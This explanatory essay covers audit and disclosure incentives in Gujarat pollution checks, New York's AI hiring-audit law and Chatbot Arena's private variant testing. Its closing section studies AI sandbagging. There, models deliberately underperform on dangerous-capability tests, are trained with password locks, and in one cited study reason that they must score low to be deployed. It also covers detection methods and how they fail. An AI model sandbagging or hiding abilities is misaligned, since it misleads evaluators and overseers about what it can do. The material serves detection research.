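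The likely reason is that random visits mostly went to plants that were not extreme polluters. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) found that a typical inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant only about half as much as an ordinary one, because it was less likely to catch an extreme polluter.

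Assigning auditors at random is useful because it stops a plant from seeking out a lenient one, but choosing which plants to inspect at random can be wasteful. The regulator still had poor information about which plants were polluting, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could provide some of the missing information.

### Bias audits in New York

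Under New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, private auditors check software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The employer must commission an independent audit for racial and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell applicants that it uses the software. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the employer, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor, much as plants did in Gujarat before the reform.

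The main result of a bias audit is an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employers and regulators commonly treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

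Most employers lease the software from a vendor, and usually neither they nor their auditors can directly access its inner workings or training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, notes that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the software and what evidence to collect. An employer may also leave out some historical data if it discloses the omission.

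For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the audits as if they were applying for jobs. In October and November 2023, the students checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a crowd-sourced tracker still showed only 25 companies with posted audits in September 2024.

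The researchers found no audit for about 95% of the employers, but they did not conclude that these employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies to it. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needs one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

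They also wrote to employers, and 26 answered. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some may well have been right. One of the other three had stopped using such software for jobs in New York to comply with the law. Another employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its software wasn't covered.

### The audits that employers paid for and kept

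The published results looked remarkably good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fall below 0.8. Several also had clients who had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to post the results.

Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers were hiding bad results, but employers had an incentive to. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for a violation. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal regulator or an applicant's lawyer bring a discrimination case that costs far more. A lawyer could reasonably advise an employer that breaking the city's law is safer than publishing a low ratio. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It didn't reply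 to the researchers, and it may simply have stopped using the software.

In Gujarat, auditors put false numbers in reports that went to the regulator. In New York the numbers may all be accurate, but the employer controls whether anyone else sees them, and assigning auditors at random wouldn't fix that. Wright and colleagues suggest defining the law's scope by what the software does, regardless of how the employer says it uses the results, requiring all reports to go into a common repository, and setting a minimum acceptable ratio.

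### The state checks the city's checking

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that state auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and that three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

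State auditors also back-checked some of the department's work on paper. The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the data and methods, how companies posted the results, and the auditors' independence. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

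These 32 companies had at least published something, so they were probably among the more diligent. The state's check couldn't show how many employers that had published nothing should have commissioned an audit. The check also compared documents with the law's requirements, which is easier than testing whether the software treats applicants fairly.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those for closer reviews of audits and demonstrations of the software. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the possible violations the state had found. Because so few complaints reached it, the department could hardly have known whether violations were widespread.

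Enforcement may get tougher. The department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's note to clients, predicts that the department will be more aggressive in general.

### Too few assessors to choose among

Gujarat had more audit capacity to assign than the new rules needed, with 42 firms auditing the study's plants in the first year. The firms were also fairly interchangeable, because measuring smoke follows a standard procedure.

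A developer of complex systems could object that its field has no such pool. Few people can assess an advanced AI model well, and an outsider may need a long time to learn how one company's systems work. The same evaluators therefore tend to return to the same companies, as METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, has done. Strict independence rules would shrink the pool further, because a waiting period for former employees would exclude some of the people who know the systems best. Even in New York, some reports may be missing because employers were still waiting for an auditor, according to Wright and colleagues.

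Duflo and colleagues accept part of this objection. Where an auditor has to invest a lot in learning about a client, as in financial accounting, they suggest assignments of more than a year. A fixed term of several years would let the auditor use that knowledge, and the developer still couldn't dismiss an auditor whose findings it disliked. The auditor and developer could become too close, as TÜV's French company and PIP did, so the term needs an end date that neither can extend.

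A shortage of assessors also doesn't justify letting the developer choose and pay them. Even if only two organisations are qualified, a regulator can pick one and pay it from a common fund. Credit ratings suggest that who pays matters even among a handful of specialists. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

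The Gujarat researchers point out that even very concentrated markets in the United States haven't kept reporting reliable without a regulator watching. They acknowledge, though, that having few assessors could in theory be an advantage, since each has a valuable reputation to protect.

Better pay might bring in more assessors. The new fee in Gujarat was nearly double what plants usually paid, and more auditors volunteered than the scheme could use. But those auditors were already certified, so this is only weak evidence that higher fees would produce new experts in a field where training takes years.

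The objection is hardest to answer for back-checks. They need fewer people than full audits (Gujarat repeated only one reading in five), but those people must be as competent as the auditors and have no stake in the result. Gujarat was able to use engineering colleges that never competed for the same plants. In a field with a dozen qualified experts, the back-checker probably knows the auditor and may expect to swap roles the next year. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues worried that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. A regulator could reduce the risk by employing a few back-checkers permanently, at salaries competitive with what developers pay.

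## Publishing only the best result: private tests on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by the votes of ordinary users. University researchers launched it in 2023 and later ran it as LMArena, and it is now a business called Arena. AI developers can test several versions of a model there before release and publish the score of only one. New York's employers had a similar choice, since they could pay for an audit and keep the result to themselves.

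### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. LMArena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings, which finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes together. It assumes that a model with rating *A* beats one with rating *B* with this probability:

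P(first model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

Two models with equal ratings are equally likely to win, and a model rated 100 points above another beats it 64% of the time. Two models can be compared without being matched directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

A rating is an estimate, and chance variation in the votes moves it up or down. The standard error is roughly the typical size of that movement. For a model facing opponents of equal strength, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, put it at 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That gives 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

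### Private tests before Llama 4

LMSYS, the group running the leaderboard in 2024, had a published policy that let developers enter unreleased models under anonymous labels (LMSYS, 2024). The developer privately received the rating and a sample of the votes, and could withdraw a model at any time. Only publicly available models went on the leaderboard. This last rule is sensible in itself, because a ranking full of models that nobody can use wouldn't help anyone choose one.

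Singh and colleagues studied how developers were using these private tests. Most of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company that suspected its own models were appearing in too few battles, so they had a stake in the answer. They assembled records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. LMArena had removed private models from the data it released, so the researchers also ran a script on the site from January to March 2025. The script asked models who they were and collected 5,864 battles.

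On the main leaderboard, 27 of the private models identified themselves as Meta's and ten as Google's. The team found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. It found none from an academic laboratory on any leaderboard. These counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. For example, some of LMArena's own experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT.

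Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models when it ran the 27 private tests. It then made one model public, in second place, according to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which doesn't name the company. LMArena later announced that Meta's entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. It also promised to add the version that people could download (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The votes for Meta's entry were real, but anyone who downloaded Llama 4 because of them got a different model.

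### The best of 27 equal models

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants, each with a true rating of 1,400, and each gets 3,000 votes. By chance, some will score 1,394 and others 1,406. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors, or 13 points, above the true rating. By publishing only that score, the developer can expect to report a rating of about 1,413 without altering any votes.

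| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Most of the excess comes from the first ten variants. Thirteen points corresponds to winning only 52% of battles instead of 50%, but ratings on the leaderboard are so close together that a few points can move a model past several others.

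Singh and colleagues tested this by entering one of Cohere's models twice without telling LMArena that the entries were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That's correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from the noise by publishing the higher one.

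The two sides disagree less about the size of this effect than their exchange suggests. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate an excess of 17.7 points, using an approximation that is too high when there are few variants. The exact figure is about 14, and LMArena's simulation gives about 11.

### Choosing a better model or a luckier score

Real variants differ, because developers train them with different data and settings. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Luck from 3,000 votes raises the total spread to about 21 points (the square root of 20² + 6.3²), and the best of 27 scores will lie about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points are real, since the top-scoring variant is usually one that voters do prefer, and about 4 are luck. When variants differ more, the developer gains more from testing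 many, but the published score is less inflated.

Much of the dispute is about which of these numbers matters. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as an unfair advantage over a developer who enters a single model, and they estimate it by simulation at about 50 points for 20 variants, though a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten. LMArena's *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to an earlier simulation, argues that counting the whole gain as unfair confuses luck with finding a better model, and that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model.

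For someone choosing a chatbot, LMArena has the better argument, because most of the gain in score reflects a real improvement in the model they will use. But Singh and colleagues are right about comparisons between companies. A developer with 27 attempts will probably outrank an equally skilled one with a single attempt, and readers may mistake the higher rank for a sign of better research.

LMArena's defence also assumes that the variant its voters like best is the best one. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on different proportions of Chatbot Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions drawn from the site, the version with the most Arena data won 49.9% of its comparisons with a rival model, and the version with none won 23.5%. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the same two versions scored 65.9% and 66.5%. LMArena points out that an AI judge, not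 human voters, marked the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show how far a rating on the real leaderboard would rise. But it suggests that a model can get much better at Arena-style questions without improving elsewhere. Choosing among 27 variants by their Arena scores also favours those that do well on such questions, even if they are no better elsewhere.

The calculation also assumes that developers test every variant to the end and pick purely by rating. In practice they look at other tests too and may not publish the top scorer, which reduces the exaggeration. But a developer can learn from the votes on one batch of variants and build a better batch for the next round. The 27 variants then aren't random draws, and no simple formula gives the expected gain.

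### What LMArena changed

LMArena denied that it had given large companies secret privileges. Its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024, and in early 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Private testing was indeed no secret, but the 2024 policy didn't mention testing many variants of one model before choosing which to release. LMArena promised to state explicitly that this was allowed.

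It also argued that the luck soon disappears, because the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release. New votes do reduce the error. If a model's first 3,000 votes overrate it by 13 points, and the site pools them with 3,000 new ones, the excess falls to about 6 points. But most people hear about a model's rank in the week of its launch, when the score still depends heavily on the old votes.

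Arena made its main correction on 18 September 2025. Since then, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model that was tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" tag after release until it has enough new votes. Arena can also drop the old votes. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, but gave no reason in the changelog.

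Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish the score of every private variant permanently, limit how many a developer could test (they suggested three at a time), and have developers disclose how many they had tested. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy dated 30 April, includes none of these measures. Developers may test as many variants as Arena's system can handle, and Arena sends them the results privately and removes the models. A reader who sees the "preliminary" tag learns that private testing took place, but not how many variants the developer tested.

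Arena is much stricter with released models. An undated version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, warns developers that once testing of a public model begins, nobody can pause it and Arena will publish the score. Applying the same rule to private variants would largely solve the problem.

Arena now has a commercial reason to be cautious about publicly listing developers' weaker variants. In 2024 the leaderboard ran on donated money and computing credits, which LMSYS said came with no strings attached. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. AI developers are the obvious customers, and few of them would welcome such a list.

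### Why silence should be bad news

Readers may not need such a list if they are suspicious enough of missing results. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out this idea in separate papers in 1981.

Suppose a developer knows its model's quality, a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. It can publish the number or withhold it, but can't falsify it, and readers know that it has the number. If every developer withheld its number, readers would assume average quality, 50, so any developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Once those developers publish, readers know that the rest are between 0 and 50, and assume 25. Now every developer above 25 has a reason to publish, which lowers the assumption to 12.5, and so on. In the end every developer except the worst publishes, and readers correctly assume that a developer that publishes nothing has the worst model.

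Economists call this process unravelling. It would make disclosure laws unnecessary if it worked reliably, but it depends on several conditions. Showing a result must cost nothing, and readers must be able to trust the results they see and work out what silence implies. They must also know that there is a result to show. Officials who hadn't heard about the dragging, for example, had no reason to be suspicious when Cruise didn't mention it.

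### When there may be no result

In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, changed one of the assumptions so that the developer has a result only with some probability *p* and can't prove when it has none. A silent developer may be hiding a bad score or may never have run the test. Readers therefore can't assume that every silent developer has the worst score. Their estimate of a silent developer's score stays above zero, so developers with poor results can hide among those with none.

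If *p* is 0.8, then 200 of 1,000 developers have no result, and their average quality is 50. If the other 800 withhold every result below 31, about 248 of them will be silent, with an average quality of 15.5. The average over all 448 silent developers is then about 31, so readers who see no result will assume 31. A developer with a 30 does better by keeping quiet, and one with a 32 does better by publishing. Nobody has a reason to change, so the cut-off is stable.

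For quality spread evenly between 0 and 100, the general formula is:

cut-off = 100 × √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

| Chance that a developer has a result | It withholds results below | Share of silent developers who are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 80% | 31 | 55% |
| 95% | 18 | 78% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | None are silent |

A developer can hide many bad results if readers have a little doubt about whether it ran the test. Even if they are 99% sure that it did, the worst 9% of results stay hidden. New York's hiring law creates this kind of doubt whenever an applicant finds no audit.

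Private variants on a leaderboard add a further difficulty because the developer does publish a score, so readers have no obvious sign that it withheld others. A reader who knew that a score was the best of 27 could discount it, but one who sees only the score doesn't know whether to subtract 13 points or none. A wary reader will also discount the scores of developers who tested only one model. Those developers would gain by announcing that they had run only one test if someone could confirm it, and Arena could because it ran all the tests itself.

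### Registering tests before running them

Restoring unravelling requires removing the doubt about whether a result exists. A developer can do that by registering a test, which means publicly recording, before it sees any results, what it will test, how, and what it will measure. If no score appears later, readers know that one is missing.

In medicine, a complete list of trials showed how much journals had overstated the success of antidepressant trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared published trials of 12 antidepressants with the trials that drug companies had registered with the FDA. The FDA considered 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals had published all but one of those. Of the other 36, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that made the outcome look positive. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that nearly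 every trial had succeeded, when only about half had. Turner and colleagues could measure the gap because the FDA's list included trials regardless of their results.

Disclosing how many tests a developer ran is a weaker measure, but it's easier and still useful. Anyone who knows the number of variants and the number of votes each received can estimate how much of a score might be luck. Publishing all the scores is better, because their spread shows how much the variants really differed, and so whether the gain was closer to the 4 points of luck or the 13 in the earlier examples.

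Both measures are easier to enforce when an outside body runs the tests. A developer can also hire its own voters, imitate the leaderboard in-house and compare hundreds of versions there before entering the best one. Nobody outside would see those tests, and perhaps not all of them should count, since developers compare versions constantly during training. A workable rule might cover the final candidates for release and any test whose result the company intends to publish. A simpler remedy, which corrects only for luck, is to retest the chosen model from scratch and publish only the new score. This doesn't require counting the tests.

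Brundage and colleagues complained in January 2026 about withheld findings, which suggests that developers' own documentation is not yet a dependable substitute for a register. Even careful documentation can leave out how many candidates a developer compared on the same test. Averaging ten runs of the released model removes most of the luck from that model's score, but it doesn't give readers this number.

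When a model's documentation omits a well-known safety test, readers can't tell whether the developer ran it and disliked the result or never ran it, which is the situation Dye described. A visible redaction, like those in some outside reviews, at least shows that something is missing. Developers could remove more of the doubt by marking each test on a standard list as reported, withheld or not run. A company that marked a test "not run" after running it would be telling a lie that an employee or auditor could expose, whereas leaving the test out carries no such risk.

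## Sandbagging: AI models that score below their ability

A developer that enters a chatbot on Chatbot Arena wants the highest possible score, but tests of dangerous capabilities give developers a reason to want a low one. These tests measure whether a model could, for example, break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs, so they can release a low-scoring model sooner and with fewer restrictions.

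Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately scores below its real ability, whether its developer designed it to or it does so on its own. A model may do this on its own if training has given it goals that its developer didn't intend, because a high score could prompt the developer to retrain it or restrict its use.

A high score is better evidence of a model's ability than a low one. A model that solves 40 hard hacking problems can solve them, unless the answers had leaked, but one that solves five may be able to solve only those five or all 40. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that testers have to judge sandbagging against the model's real capability, which they may not know. Researchers measured a Volkswagen's real emissions by driving it on ordinary roads, but waiting to see whether someone makes a weapon with a model would be too dangerous a way to learn what it can do.

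### Three causes of a low score

The most ordinary reason a model scores below its ability is poor elicitation, meaning the tester hasn't drawn out its best performance. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations* gives the example of a user who hasn't asked a clear enough question. A bigger budget can matter too. In 2025 Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered it plausible that the model could reliably do many hour-long software tasks in a very expensive set-up, such as one that compares 1,000 attempts and takes a vote.

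Developers can also deliberately hold a model back. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on how well it helped users build advanced AI models. The company disclosed this in a 319-page document about the model, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), but users got no notice when the limits applied. Researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The company apologised and made the limits visible.

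Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid helping people willing to break its terms of service, so this was hardly an attempt to cheat on a safety test. But an outside evaluator who had missed that passage and tested how well Fable 5 could do AI research would probably have underestimated it. Fable 5's other safeguards also interfered with testing. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model answered any prompt that the safeguards flagged, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators using the company's coding tool had to search separate logs to learn which model had answered.

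A developer can even suppress an ability by accident if it tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only stops the model from showing that knowledge.

The remaining possibility is that the model underperforms as a strategy of its own. In that case an honest developer may be as badly misled as the outside evaluator. The developer is still better able to investigate, because it has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the computers to study them.

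The cause of a low score matters because different causes require very different remedies. Poor elicitation requires better testing, and hidden limits require disclosure. If a model underperforms strategically, its developer has reason to doubt everything else it has observed about the model's behaviour.

### Can models do it, and do they?

In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues showed that developers could get language models to underperform on questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on general ones, sometimes with only an instruction. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and to aim for a chosen score.

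*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that models instructed to answer wrongly reveal little about motives. In one study, researchers told the model to give a wrong answer whenever a correct one might provide dangerous information, and it did. In another study the paper describes, researchers gave the model the goal of advancing mathematics and warned that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It then did worse, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is closer to a strategy, but the researchers still supplied both the goal and the threat.

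The criticism is fair about the model's own strategy, but it doesn't address the risk from a dishonest developer, who could lower the model's score on dangerous subjects only, if a sentence of instructions is enough to do that.

A model's written reasoning may also reveal that it is underperforming deliberately. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined models that underperformed in situations designed to encourage it, and found that they nearly always wrote down the decision first. A search for 22 telltale terms, combined with an AI classifier for subtler phrasing, was enough to detect these statements. The check requires access to the model's reasoning, and it fails when a model underperforms without reasoning about it.

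### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough blind test of detection methods. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. Another team of three or four people had to identify those two models and the tests on which they underperformed.

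The researchers had to be certain which models were sandbagging, so they required both sandbagging models to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when given a password that the investigators didn't have. The three benign models had to score within five points of the models they came from, but they could have odd, harmless habits. The tests covered reasoning, programming, hard science questions, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses.

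The investigators had much more access than most outside assessors get. They received the full weights of all five models, could change any input, and had a smaller model they knew to be benign for comparison. They didn't know how the other team had trained its models, and they weren't allowed to identify the original models, since comparing scores with the originals would have made the game too easy. They had 160 person-hours for a phase without further training of the models, then 80 more for a phase with it.

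| Model | What it really did | Investigators' confidence that it was sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on the hacking test only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Nothing wrong | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Nothing wrong | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Nothing wrong | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the investigators classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than coin tosses would on average. They wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. With training, they classified two correctly. Their confidence percentages probably overstate how sure they were, because the rules counted a sandbagger as caught only if they reported at least 90% confidence.

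The most embarrassing case was Yew, a copy of the small model that served as the investigators' trusted comparison, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The investigators expected a bigger model to do better, so they found its ordinary failures suspicious.

The investigators had done much better in a practice game with five simpler models. They caught one of the two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other, and accused none of the benign models. So these methods have some value when nobody has worked hard to defeat them.

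### Questioning the models and reading their answers

The investigators read transcripts and had AI agents compare them. This worked in the practice game, where one model's mistakes were obviously intentional. In the main game they found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers, and its wrong answers looked like a weaker model's honest mistakes. In 2024, Van der Weij and colleagues had only moderate success in getting models to imitate weaker ones.

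The AI agents also raised false alarms. One accused Baobab partly because its score of 49.9% was so close to half, which the agent took as a sign that the model was trying to look average.

The investigators also tried different prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether any raised a score unexpectedly. Oak's hacking score rose by eight points, so they suspected it, correctly. But benign models also improved, sometimes more than Cedar did, and different models responded to different prompts. The trusted model was therefore a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

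Asking a model whether it is sandbagging is not conclusive, because some ordinary models can confess falsely. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested various models with 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, which had served as the trusted model in the auditing game, gave six false confessions. The larger Llama-3.3-70B gave three, and three other ordinary models gave none.

Psychologists have a method for catching people who fake memory loss. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 questions right by guessing. The chance of getting ten or fewer is about one in 7,000, so a person who scores that low almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this method on small language models instructed to underperform, but they didn't score below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation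 Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one of them, Llama-3-8B, mostly picked answers by their position in the list. The method would also miss a model that underperformed only enough to seem mediocre, since that doesn't require scoring below chance.

### Looking inside

An assessor who has the weights can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. The investigators trained simple classifiers, called probes, on activations recorded while each model played an honest or a dishonest character. They then checked whether the activations during the tests looked more like the dishonest ones.

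On Cedar, the probes signalled deception across many tests. This was the best evidence available before the training phase, but the investigators didn't trust it enough to act on it. Their caution was reasonable, because the same kind of probe also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and Maple looked deceptive until the researchers later compared it with a broader set of ordinary conversations. On Oak, the probes didn't work at all.

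After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding random noise to the weights, reasoning that this might disrupt the underperformance before it damaged the ability. The best score with noise was on average 9% above the original on tests where a model was sandbagging and 4% above it on other tests. That difference is too small and too inconsistent to show that a model is sandbagging. Other tools for interpreting activations found some suspicious patterns in both sandbagging models, but they also found a pattern related to refusing requests in the unmodified model from which both were made.

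### Why one correct answer can reveal a hidden ability

Training the models further was the most effective method in the game. It works like this:

1. The assessor tests the model and records its score.
2. The assessor obtains a correct worked answer to one of the test's questions. The investigators used answers from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.
3. The model trains on this answer repeatedly. Each pass changes the weights slightly so that the model becomes more likely to produce the same text.
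4. The assessor runs the whole test again. One worked chemistry problem can't teach a model chemistry, so a big improvement on the other questions most likely comes from knowledge that the model already had. Training has only made the model more inclined to use it.
5. The assessor does the same with a comparison model known to be honest, to see how much improvement to expect from a model with nothing to hide.

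Training Cedar on a single example raised its scores above the level that its password unlocked, and the investigators correctly changed their minds about it. They ran out of time during the game to train Oak on the hacking test, and trained it on reasoning and programming questions instead. Its hacking score didn't improve, and they wrongly became less suspicious. The researchers later found that training on the hacking test would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Training therefore has to use the same kind of task that the model may be underperforming on.

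Training also raised the scores of honest models. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and so did the trusted model on some of the reasoning questions. In noughts and crosses, most models got close to a perfect score because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves. The investigators also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score, which adds some luck to the result, as choosing the best of 27 variants does on a leaderboard. A fair comparison requires the same selection for the comparison model.

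These false alarms would outnumber the correct detections if sandbagging were rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and the method flags 90 of them along with 20% of the other 900. It flags 270 models in all, and only a third of those are sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use training to remove any underperformance without first trying to prove that it exists. This makes sense for a safety decision, which depends on what the model can do, whatever the reason for its original score. But the new score may be too high. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password. In a test of dangerous capabilities, it is better to overestimate a model's ability than to underestimate it.

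The procedure asks a lot of the developer:

- It has to hand over the weights, or train the model on the assessor's behalf.
- Somebody has to pay for the computing, since each test and each model needs its own training run.
- The assessor needs correct answers to learn from, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.
- The assessor needs a comparison model, ideally one of similar ability. A developer could supply an earlier model, but then somebody has to establish that the earlier one was honest.

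Researchers have made some progress on the shortage of correct answers. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) trained sandbagging models with supervisors weaker than the models. Training the models to imitate the supervisor's answers stopped the sandbagging, and rewarding good answers then brought out their full ability. Rewards alone almost always taught the models to exploit the supervisor's mistakes, and imitation alone was not enough when the supervisor was much weaker. The tasks were short and had a single step, as The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* points out, so the method may work less well on long projects.

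Both experiments used models that researchers had trained to underperform. A model that underperforms strategically, without being trained to, might behave differently. It might perform at full ability whenever it detects training and underperform again afterwards. Ryd and colleagues found that their method fails if a model can distinguish training from later use.

### What developers argued about their own models

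Anthropic has checked its strongest models for sandbagging mainly by reading what they write. A summary titled *Sandbagging* reports that, for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, an older Claude model graded 1,000 test transcripts from 0 to 10 for refusals, deliberate mistakes and similar signs. Of these, 597 came from biology tests of a "helpful-only" variant, which is less inclined to refuse. Using that variant is a good way to rule out refusals as the cause of a low score. But transcript grading is the method that found nothing wrong with Cedar.

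*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful audit at Anthropic. A person working with an automated agent identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared two benign ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their intent, so this audit resembles the practice game more than the main one.

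In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A central claim of the report was that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation of the report, makes clear that this term meant the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. It doesn't cover every ability a model hasn't shown, so a model that is poor at evading monitors could still deliberately underperform on a chemistry test.

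Anthropic's argument relies heavily on this claim, because if its models can't act covertly, the lack of evidence for severe misbehaviour is good evidence that there isn't any. In the formula for what a pass is worth, Anthropic was arguing that *h*, the probability that a defect stays hidden, is small. But it acknowledged that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, and it relied partly on the judgement that current models aren't capable enough to carry out a complicated harmful plan. Sandbagging could make a model look less capable than it is, so that judgement needs support from something other than ordinary test scores. Anthropic also argued that sandbagging alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe and might be caught. Its main concern about sandbagging was models that put too little effort into safety research.

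In 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 had little strategic reason to pretend to be weak. It reasoned that the model's unreliability already limited how widely the company used it, so a model that wanted opportunities for sabotage would do better to look capable. METR questioned part of this argument, replying that a misaligned model might want to hide its abilities or mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

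Both arguments can be right, but about different tests. A model is used more widely if it does well on ordinary programming, but restricted if it does well on a test of weapons knowledge. The incentive to underperform is therefore strongest, and Anthropic's argument weakest, on the tests that matter most for safety.

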